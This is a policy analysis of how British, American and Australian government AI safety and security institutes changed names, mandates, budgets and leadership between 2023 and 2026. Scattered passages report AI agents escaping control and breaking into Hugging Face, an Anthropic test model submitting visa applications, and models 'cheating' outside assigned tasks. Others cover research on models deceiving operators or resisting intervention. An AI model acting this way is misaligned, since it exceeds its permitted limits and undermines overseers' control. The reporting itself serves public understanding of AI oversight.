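The two sides could agree that a vague title does little damage if the body's tasks and priorities are precise. Suppose a minister instructs an institute to test whether each new frontier model can help someone develop biological weapons, finish each test within six weeks, and reserve a fifth of its staff time for systems used in public services. The staff could follow these instructions whether the institute's name included "safety", "security" or "measurement". They could not work out from Habli's definition alone which model to test first.

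People who want a definition would have to accept instructions that don't explain why a fifth of staff time is the right share, while those who think a definition unnecessary would have to accept that goodwill and a flexible word are not enough and that somebody must put the priorities in writing. The camps would then argue about the share for much the same reasons they now argue about what "safety" means. But a minister can set the share for one year and change it the next, and everyone can check whether the institute kept to it.

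The page would also have to name the person who decides unforeseen cases. Otherwise, the next time agents do something unexpected, staff would have to work out from the title whether it was their job.

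## How the British institute's work changed with its name

The British institute has had four names since 2023, which makes it the best available test of whether a public body's name affects its work. The test is imperfect because ministers changed the institute's instructions along with its name, and the government, the budget and the AI models were changing too. Still, the government published what it wanted at each stage, and the institute has since published enough to allow a comparison.

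### From building AI to testing it

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. The taskforce's main job was to help Britain build and use such models, including in public services. The government wanted the models to be safe and reliable, but the taskforce's purpose was not yet to look for dangers in them.

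By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in its first progress report it described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks at the frontier of AI. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, which took over the research on risk, while the science department remained responsible for finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

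Within seven months, a taskforce for spreading AI became an institute for finding its dangers, a larger change in the work than came with any later renaming. The government wanted something different from the taskforce as it prepared for the Bletchley summit, and the new name came afterwards. The taskforce was recruiting people to study risk before "safety" appeared in its name, so the word can't have caused the change.

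The founding paper set four areas for early testing, and they covered much more than catastrophe. To assess effects on society, the UK government planned to examine psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased answers and systemic discrimination, partly by studying how people used models after release. It also suggested research on ways to find bias in training data. To assess loss of control, testers would look for models that could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt when people tried to intervene. The government wrote that both safety and security were in scope, so the institute could study hackers under its original name.

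### Two years as a safety institute

In November 2024, the institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, reported in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models. The tests covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, agents that act on their own, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society.

The testers first used automated tests with hundreds of questions to get a quick idea of what a model could do. Experts on a particular threat then questioned it in depth. The institute also ran "human uplift" studies, which resembled randomised medical trials. Novices or computer science students used AI while attempting a potentially harmful task, and researchers measured whether it helped them.

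Ilott and Leung also said the institute was paying for outside research on the systemic risks of AI, offering a bounty for new tests, and looking for collaborators on safeguards, the science of evaluation and safety cases. It had also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other governments and some leading AI companies were using.

Ilott and Leung did not mention bias. Their examples of what the institute should measure were cyber-attacks, models that resist human control, and models that persuade and manipulate populations. The institute's first published results, in February 2024, had included a finding that models could give biased answers. But by its first anniversary, three months before a minister ruled the subject out, its leaders were describing its work without mentioning bias.

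### What ministers changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle renamed the institute on 14 February 2025 and excluded bias and freedom of speech from its work. He also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers using AI to make sexual images of children. In his Munich speech, Kyle said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly. The institute would continue its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the loss of human control.

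Ministers were less consistent about whether any of this was new. In the press release, the UK government said that the institute's focus would be "clearer than ever" and announced the crime team, while Kyle promised that its work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The same day, he wrote to Chi Onwurah, the committee chair, that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which reads more like an instruction about future work than a description of what it had been doing.

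The statements are compatible if the institute was already paying little attention to bias, which is roughly what the 2024 review suggests. But "always" goes too far, because bias was on the government's list in 2023 and the institute did some work on it at first.

Some journalists took the new name to mean a narrower job. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* said that "safety" had a wider scope, including misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. SC Magazine UK connected the name with the change of government, but that doesn't explain the timing by itself. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and the institute kept its old name for another seven months. Ilott and Leung's review, written four months after the election, still included effects on society among the subjects of testing.

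### The work under the new name

In May 2025 the institute published a research agenda. It now treated criminal misuse as a separate subject, alongside cyber misuse and dangerous science, but most of the rest would have been familiar to staff in 2024. The agenda included autonomous systems, safeguards and ways to control AI. It also covered how well society can withstand AI's effects and how AI influences the people who use it, two subjects that few people would call security.

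Two months later the institute and other funders opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Badly aligned systems are a central worry for people who hold the catastrophic view.

The AI Security Institute also continued to study AI's effects on society. In December 2025 it published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. Training models to be politically persuasive made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and also less accurate. That month the institute also reported that nearly a tenth of people in the UK used chatbots or similar systems for emotional purposes every week. A hostile state could exploit a persuasive chatbot, but it is hard to see lonely people talking to one as a matter of national security or crime. Staff may have begun some of this research under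 the old name, but they seem to have been allowed to finish it under the new one.

In 2026 the institute studied what it calls "cheating", when a model acts outside its assigned task or breaks the testers' rules. According to the summary of the research in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), such behaviour could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. By October, after the year's escapes, the institute was also due to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on ways to contain agents that cause incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

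The institute's directors then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. Although the institute has "security" in its name, its directors were recognisably expressing the worry behind the catastrophic view, if less strongly than Yudkowsky might have.

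| Subject | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Tests of what models could do | Continued, with much harder hacking tests |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous agents | Continued, with research on cheating and a warning to the prime minister |
| Alignment | Research on safer AI systems in the 2023 plan | A £15 million fund with partners |
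| Persuasion and emotional effects | Part of the work on society | Continued, with results in December 2025 |
| Bias | In the 2023 plan and first results, absent from the 2024 review | Out of scope |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cyber-crime in the 2023 plan, but no crime team | A team that works with the Home Office |

### Did the name change the work?

The institute kept working on alignment and loss of control after the name change, and alignment gained its own fund. A literal reading of "security" would have excluded both, since neither requires an attacker. This suggests that the new name mostly described work the institute already did. The clearest changes were the crime team and the ban on bias work, both of which Kyle ordered explicitly. He could have given the same orders without renaming the institute, whose founding paper already covered security and the risk of AI helping cyber-criminals.

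The case that the name changed the work is stronger for bias. Before February 2025, a claimants' group that wanted the institute to examine a biased fraud detector could have pointed out that systemic discrimination was on the institute's list. Since then, the institute's director has been able to answer that bias is out of scope. Some projects may never have been proposed as a result, and a comparison of published work can't detect those.

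Outsiders also treat the remit as a limit. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want the institute to help build up the British firms that check AI systems for customers. They think this would go beyond its remit as a security research body, so ministers would have to widen its mandate. Their argument might have been easier to win under the 2023 founding paper, in which the government suggested that the institute could develop ways to verify whether AI systems complied with British or foreign rules.

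The published record may also make the shift towards security look smaller than it was. Ilott and Leung said the institute couldn't release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. In Munich, Kyle said the government would share with allies the results of the wider testing he had ordered, but couldn't discuss them in public. Work on weapons is more likely to be secret than work on how people use chatbots, so the institute could have moved many staff from chatbot work to weapons work without outsiders noticing.

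Continuity of staff probably mattered too. Ian Hogarth chaired the institute before and after the renaming. Jade Leung co-wrote the 2024 review as chief technology officer and still held that post in September 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would step back from it. Researchers hired to study dangerous capabilities and loss of control would tend to keep studying them under the new name.

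By then ministers were again using the word "safety", which Kyle had removed from the institute's name. The Cabinet Office praised Leung's work on "AI safety and security". In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham proposed an international agreement on "AI safety", the Manchester Compact, and the government announced a new task for the institute, publishing details of new international standards. Burnham did not restore "safety" to the institute's name.

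### Models, money and access

The models also improved over this period. In February 2025, Kyle told his Munich audience that AI models had first reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions in 2024. Less than two years after that speech, the institute was struggling to build hacking tests that would last.

Its hardest such test, Zero Energy, simulated the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, and the institute said the test was solved the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A real break-in might have been harder, because the simulated company had no human defenders and the usual safeguards against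 helping with attacks were absent. But the institute thought the models could probably do more than it had managed to show.

Testers had worried about underestimating models from the beginning, and the 2023 plan included research on that problem. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported new guidance on those gaps. The Jakarta Post also reported that the speed of progress had caught the institute off guard. This could count as a failure, since the institute's original mission was to minimise surprise, or equally as a success, since the surprise came in a simulated network rather than a real one.

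With models like these, an institute called "Safety" would probably have done more work on hacking too, because the 2023 plan included it. Kyle's instruction to test models from everywhere is easier to connect with a particular result. The institute found that two openly released Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But the instruction may have changed the emphasis of the institute's work more than its scope, since the founding paper had promised to consider open-source systems.

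The institute's largest recent funding increases came long after it was renamed. In October 2026, after a series of incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models, the government promised it an additional £120 million, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The timing suggests that ministers were responding to those incidents. Downing Street later gave a figure of £500 million, but that total covered frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the annual budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million, an eighth of the institute's own, which implies that the British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year.

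### Which department, and under what law?

After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* reported the same move, and in September the Cabinet Office announced Leung's new role. The institute's own website was out of date in late November, when the page announcing de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still described it as a research organisation within the science department.

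Some accounts place the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet instead. Burnham created this office to combine his own staff with the core of the Cabinet Office, so the two descriptions may mean much the same thing. The office also has an AI Taskforce, which is easy to confuse with the taskforces of 2023. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy and find ways for Britain to benefit from the technology. That is closer to the original purpose of the Foundation Model Taskforce than to the institute's work.

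The move weakens part of the case for the 2025 renaming. Kyle had defended the exclusion of bias by saying that his department was dealing with it elsewhere. That department no longer exists, and the government's summary of the changes does not assign the two programmes he named to another department. They may well continue, but possibly under a different minister from the one in charge of the institute. A body can safely exclude a harm because another team handles it only if somebody keeps checking that the other team still exists.

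The institute also appears to have no statutory basis. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to give it one, which they called critical to its power and independence. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that it still had no legal power to make companies share their models and only legislation could change this. When ministers promised stronger protections in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on AI developers.

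No statute establishes the institute, so ministers can rename it, move it or change its tasks without passing a law, as they have done repeatedly. The institute also depends on companies' goodwill, which a foreign government can influence. In September 2026, the White House asked AI companies to hold new models back from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute went without new models for 17 days, an interruption of a kind that none of its name changes had caused. It then resumed testing with models that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

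## How successive American governments changed the mandate

The main American body that tests advanced AI models was founded as the US AI Safety Institute in the same week of November 2023 as its British counterpart. It has had two more names since. In Britain, Labour kept the institute it inherited from the Conservatives. Donald Trump had promised to undo Joe Biden's AI policy and cancelled the central part of it on his first day back in office. The American case is therefore a harder test of whether a mandate built on the disputed word "safety" can survive a change of government.

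### An institute built on an order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it without Congress's approval. Biden gave the Commerce Department several tasks, including writing guidelines for testing AI models. The department founded the institute to help with these tasks and placed it inside NIST, its standards agency.

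Biden listed eight aims in his executive order. Safety and security came first, while civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy had separate headings. He took his definition of "artificial intelligence" from an existing law but didn't define "AI safety". His headings suggest that he saw biased decisions mainly as a civil rights matter. The Commerce Department gave the institute a wider job, which included standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and research on both known harms and new risks.

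In May 2024 the institute published its vision, which started from the principles that people will benefit from AI only if it is safe and that safety depends on science. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the organisations that work on the subject. None of these goals specified a harm, so a director could have used any of them to justify an audit of the biased fraud detector or a test of whether a model helps with pathogens. The president's advisory committee was urging the institute to do both kinds of work. Like the British institute, it had fairly clear methods but no order of priorities, and it depended on companies to give it their models.

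### What outlived the order

Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A second order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January, required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. The institute survived both orders and kept its name for more than four months. The Commerce Department had founded it, so cancelling Biden's order removed the original reason for the institute but not its staff or its place in NIST.

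In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that censorship and regulation had held innovators back. The new centre was to be industry's main government contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with companies, look for security weaknesses in foreign AI systems, and argue against foreign rules that burden American firms. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the centre describes its work as measuring the "demonstrable risks" of advanced AI. The centre studies, for example, whether hostile actors could use models to help develop chemical or biological weapons.

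The word "demonstrable" limits the centre's scope less than it seems to. The fraud detector's errors are easy to demonstrate from the welfare office's own records, yet the Commerce Department doesn't seem to have wanted the centre to look for them. Loss of control was hard to demonstrate in June 2025, but became much easier to demonstrate a year later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The department's examples, such as hacking and biological weapons, were a better guide for staff than the word "demonstrable".

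Much of the testing continued. The institute's national security taskforce of experts from across government was still advising the centre's testers in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and companies often supplied versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. But NIST had renegotiated its earlier agreements with companies to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan.

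The centre's aims changed more than its tests. In February 2026 it launched a programme of standards for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents the programme as a way to help people adopt agents with confidence while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". An engineer might write much the same security standard whether the aim was to prevent accidents or to help American companies sell agents, but a director choosing which standard to write first would need to know which aim mattered more.

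In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the consortium's activities had been unclear because NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or achievements. One of the consortium's six new groups still has "bias" in its title, but its work is rather different from what the word used to cover. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* explains that this group will work with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can use language models. That is unlikely to help a family whose benefits have stopped because they were wrongly flagged. In Britain, by contrast, much of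 the old work continued under a new name.

### Old tasks in a new order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins with cyber defence, and agencies had to prioritise protecting military and civilian government networks. Trump also asked for the government to have a month of access to advanced models before their public release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

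The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for Congress, lists each of the order's tasks with the agency responsible and the deadline. For example, the committee in charge of national security systems had until 2 July to prioritize those systems' cybersecurity. People who hold the no-definition view want instructions like these, because an official can carry them out without a theory of AI safety.

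The Congressional Research Service notes that some of these tasks resemble those in the Biden order, which Trump had cancelled 16 months earlier. But Biden had used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report on their largest training runs, whereas Trump's oversight of new models is voluntary. There was still no agreement on the meaning of "AI safety", so Trump probably revived some of the work because models had since become much better at hacking.

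### From "artificial" to "super"

At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump complained that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or historical documents.

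The administration's stated reason was that the old term implied mere imitation or automation of human intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reported another reason, that Trump wanted to improve AI's public image. It cited a poll in which 71 per cent of people preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

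By the day after the order, NIST had retitled its general web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that in October the department extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles, but kept the old term in legal language. Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". He named no penalty, and *What’s In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, reassured companies that the order imposes no duties on private parties.

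The testing centre was renamed too. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which requested public comments on a draft, confirmed the new initials on 24 November. Testers usually use "uplift" for the extra help a model gives someone with a task, as in the British studies of novices. The centre could have published guidance on this under any of its three names.

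For now, "super intelligence" means the same as "artificial intelligence" did. Trump took his definition from the one for artificial intelligence in a law of January 2021, as Biden had. The law firm Wiley quotes the definition in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. It covers any machine that works towards goals set by people and whose predictions, advice or decisions affect a physical or virtual environment, so it includes the welfare office's fraud detector.

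The change also means that people who hold the catastrophic view can no longer rely on the word "superintelligence" to convey what they mean. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, it meant AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. An official using the federal definition would read that call as a proposal to ban even spam filters.

Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition that Congress could enact. The definition has to reflect the capabilities he described at the start of the order, where he wrote that frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". The fraud detector doesn't do more than that, so if Congress replaced the old definition with one like that, laws that now cover simple systems might stop covering them. Wiley's lawyers thought the administration might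 expand the definition, while Arnold & Porter allowed for either a broader or a narrower one.

The deadline was 28 November 2026. No proposal seems to have become public by late November, and the order doesn't require the White House to publish one. Even a good definition of the technology would not settle which of its harms a public body should work on.

### The Super Intelligence Force

According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump announced a taskforce called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, the week after he met leaders of the largest American AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice-chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026)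 also lists the vice-president and the treasury secretary as members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* includes the defence secretary as well, and names a former secretary of state among the outside participants.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that this began a 120-day term, which would end on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, the members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk:

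- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and uses of AI that can be either civilian or military;
- "model control and accountability".

The Force must give the president a broader report at the end of its term. Hindustan Times says it will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The Force will also look at industries including finance, energy, transport and agriculture, and at threats to the water supply.

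The model that helps a novice make a pathogen clearly belongs under biosecurity, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belong under model control. The fraud detector might fall under civil liberties, though neither list mentions discrimination. Three weeks before the meeting, Trump had criticised warnings that AI could "kill us all". His officials could evidently study how to control models without accepting the reasoning behind the catastrophic view.

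Consumers have a less definite place. In the post founding the Force, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump said he wanted it to protect the interests of all Americans and coordinate the government's "engagement with Consumers, Public Interest Groups, and Religious Organizations". Engagement could mean little more than meetings. Consumer protection is not one of the three areas in the science advisers' report. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission could still raise the subject, since the commission protects consumers from fraud and deception.

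The first aim in Trump's post was to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". That aim can conflict with the others. Suppose the Force learned that an American company's new model sometimes escaped its controls. Delaying the model would give engineers time to fix it, but it would also give Chinese companies time to catch up. Trump didn't say in the post which aim the chair should put first, and a definition of AI safety wouldn't settle that either.

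The Force's powers are also doubtful. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies that delays in reporting such incidents "will not be tolerated". But the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. One vice-chair is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). According to Hindustan Times, the charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to make such reports, which suggests that the Force cannot yet demand them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

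Another working group will deal with the White House accord, in which six companies made voluntary commitments on frontier models. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Force can ask whether a company has kept these promises, but the accord is not a law.

### The Justice Department's taskforce

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own. The attorney general had established it in a memo dated 13 October, two days before the White House's Force adopted its charter. National Law Review quotes six tasks from the memo:

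- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- keep investigations by different offices from conflicting;
- recommend priorities for enforcement;
- act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force;
- take over the work of an earlier AI taskforce and coordinate civil lawsuits that the department brings;
- write guidance on prosecutions and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

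This taskforce has the clearest scope of the American bodies. It deals with foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI to break the law, which is close to the pure security view. The department it serves can charge people with crimes. Prosecutors may have to notify the taskforce before they open or resolve AI cases. This could slow investigations, according to National Law Review.

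But existing law limits what the taskforce can do about accidents. The main federal law against hacking mostly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in at Hugging Face. Biased systems may also get little attention. MeriTalk says the taskforce includes the department's antitrust, fraud and national security divisions, but doesn't mention its civil rights division.

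### Which parts were clear

The three White House and Commerce Department bodies had different weaknesses.

| Part of the mandate | AI Safety Institute | The centre that replaced it | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad, with no order of priority | Clearer: mainly weapons, hacking and foreign systems | Several lists of risks, with no order of priority |
| Tasks | Fairly clear: research, tests and guidelines | Clear: tests, agreements and standards | Clear: coordinate agencies and report in 120 days |
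| Powers | Voluntary access to models | Voluntary access to models | No new rules so far |
| Budget | Small | About $10 million a year | None reported |
| Measure of success | None | None, though NIST counts evaluations | A report on time, but no test of its effects |
| Answers to | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with growing White House control | The president and his chief of staff |

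Lutnick made the centre's scope and tasks clearer than the institute's had been, but by 2026 the centre's main problem was knowing whom it answered to. CNA, citing The Information, reported that six months earlier he had invited two White House officials, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, to help manage it. The administration was now planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to those two. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The centre had also lost a director after three months. If the commerce secretary and the White House wanted different models tested first, the centre's testers could not use a definition of AI safety to decide whom to obey.

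No body in the table has a good measure of success. The centre's count of more than 40 evaluations measures how much it has done, but not whether its work led a company to fix a dangerous model or whether it missed one. The Force could likewise deliver its report on 12 February without reducing any risk.

### A missing definition or a political disagreement?

If Biden had defined AI safety in 2023, he would probably have put the definition in his executive order, and Trump would have cancelled it with the rest of the order. The definition of artificial intelligence survived because Congress had put it in a statute. But that definition did not help the institute, because it describes a technology and not a public body's job.

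The content of a definition might have mattered a little. If Biden had limited AI safety to weapons and loss of control, Republicans would have found it harder to associate the institute with censorship, whereas the advisory committee's broad definition would have given Lutnick more to object to. Because the term was left undefined, critics could attribute to the institute whatever they disliked about AI policy, which may have made it an easier target.

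Trump's officials probably attacked Biden's approach to AI safety because they thought the government was asking too much of companies, not because the term was unclear. They didn't complain that they couldn't tell what Biden's officials had meant by safety. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made the same case to the UN Security Council in September 2026, when he praised "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear" and rejected any global regulator. People who understand every definition of AI safety could still disagree about whether he was right or reckless.

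Disagreement between the parties explains the changes of 2025 better than those of 2026, when the same president was in office throughout. In June he asked for early access to models, and in October his officials put model control on the Force's list of risks. More capable models and a series of incidents better explain both changes. The order that renamed AI, issued between the two, had more to do with the technology's image than with any particular harm.

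Work lasted when both administrations wanted it. Testing AI models for weapons and hacking skills began under Biden and continued through a change of president and two changes to the institute's name, although no statute required it. Bias had also been within the institute's broad remit, and an official committee had recommended work on it, but the new administration didn't want the centre to work on it.

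## Whether a safety leader can act without an agreed definition

Presidents and ministers decided what the American and British bodies were for, but the people they appointed hired the staff and chose the first projects. On one version of the argument from the missing definition, those choices cause the damage. When a government leaves the scope open in the founding text, the person it appoints fills the gap with what he or she already knows and hires people who know similar things. Critics then judge the leader by a definition of AI safety that the leader never accepted.

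If this is right, a leader's background should predict the body's work better than its written tasks do, and critics should complain about the leader's idea of safety. The first prediction is hard to test because ministers choose leaders. A minister who wants work on extinction risk will tend to appoint someone who worries about extinction, so the leader's background and the body's work will match regardless of what the founding text says.

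### Ian Hogarth

*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a UK government press release from June 2023, defined Hogarth's task loosely. His taskforce had to "look at the risks surrounding AI". He would lead research on AI safety before that autumn's summit and contribute to work on international standards. He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, with delegated authority to make quick decisions. The government compared the taskforce to its Vaccine Taskforce, which had a more obvious test of success, getting vaccines to people in Britain.

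The government deliberately left the taskforce's scope open. It promised to check Hogarth's business interests regularly because the scope and programme were still developing. He had already agreed to sell shares in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for those models, but nobody could identify every possible conflict of interest before knowing what the taskforce would do.

Hogarth had founded a venture capital fund and the concert-discovery company Songkick, and had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. Two months before his appointment, he argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) reported his appointment alongside experts' warnings about extinction.

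His first recruits reflected that worry. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023) lists seven advisers, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and three national security officials. None of the seven came from a trade union, a consumer group or an equality body. The taskforce had also hired researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, which both focus on catastrophic risk. In the same week, the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce to push for laws protecting workers.

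The British case partly supports the idea that people matter more than the founding text. The government put bias on the new institute's list in November 2023, yet the institute's leaders didn't mention it in their review a year later. Staff had been hired to study dangerous capabilities and had mostly done so. But Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety before he appointed Hogarth, so he may have chosen Hogarth for his views. The case fits the argument about critics less well. When the government excluded bias in 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute blamed the government, and Hogarth kept his job.

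### Elizabeth Kelly and Paul Christiano

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department appointed Elizabeth Kelly to direct the US AI Safety Institute and coordinate it with other government work on AI. She had advised President Biden on economic policy and helped draft his executive order on AI. Few people objected publicly to a White House policy adviser taking an administrative job.

Christiano's appointment as the institute's head of AI safety two months later was more contentious. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, which worked on alignment and tested models for dangerous capabilities. In 2023 he had said on a podcast that there might be a 50/50 chance of "doom" soon after AI reached human level.

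In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment became official, the technology site VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST, the institute's parent agency, had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the agency's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process.

VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources who it said had direct knowledge. It didn't establish how many employees objected, and later coverage mostly repeated its account. No resignation over the appointment seems to have become public. The report is fair evidence that some employees were unhappy, but poor evidence of a wider revolt. The alleged complaints concerned independence and hiring as well as what counts as safety, and an agreed definition would not have resolved those about hiring.

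The Commerce Department gave Christiano a narrower task than his title suggested. He was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities relevant to national security, and advise on reducing the risks. By the end of 2024, the American and British institutes had published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking and software development. These tests fit both his instructions and his background, so we can't tell from them which mattered more. But anyone could compare the tests with his written task, whatever they thought of effective altruism.

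Kelly left in February 2025, after Trump had cancelled the order that she helped to write. The testing of models continued.

### Kate Conroy

Australia provides a better test because its government described the person it wanted before choosing one. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for a general manager of the Australian AI Safety Institute with "deep familiarity with technical (frontier) AI and safety research". The manager would also have to deal with the intelligence agencies. The suitable degrees listed ranged from computer science to law and didn't include philosophy, though the list ended with "other relevant disciplines".

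In May 2026 the job went to Kate Conroy, a philosopher. Her doctorate covered the theory of knowledge, cognitive science and applied ethics, according to *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, a speaker's biography from ASPI, an Australian defence think tank. According to ABC News (2026), she co-wrote a framework for governments' own use of AI that became the national standard in 2024. She also leads work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, where she helped introduce an AI system on a patrol aircraft and called the system "a helper, not a decider".

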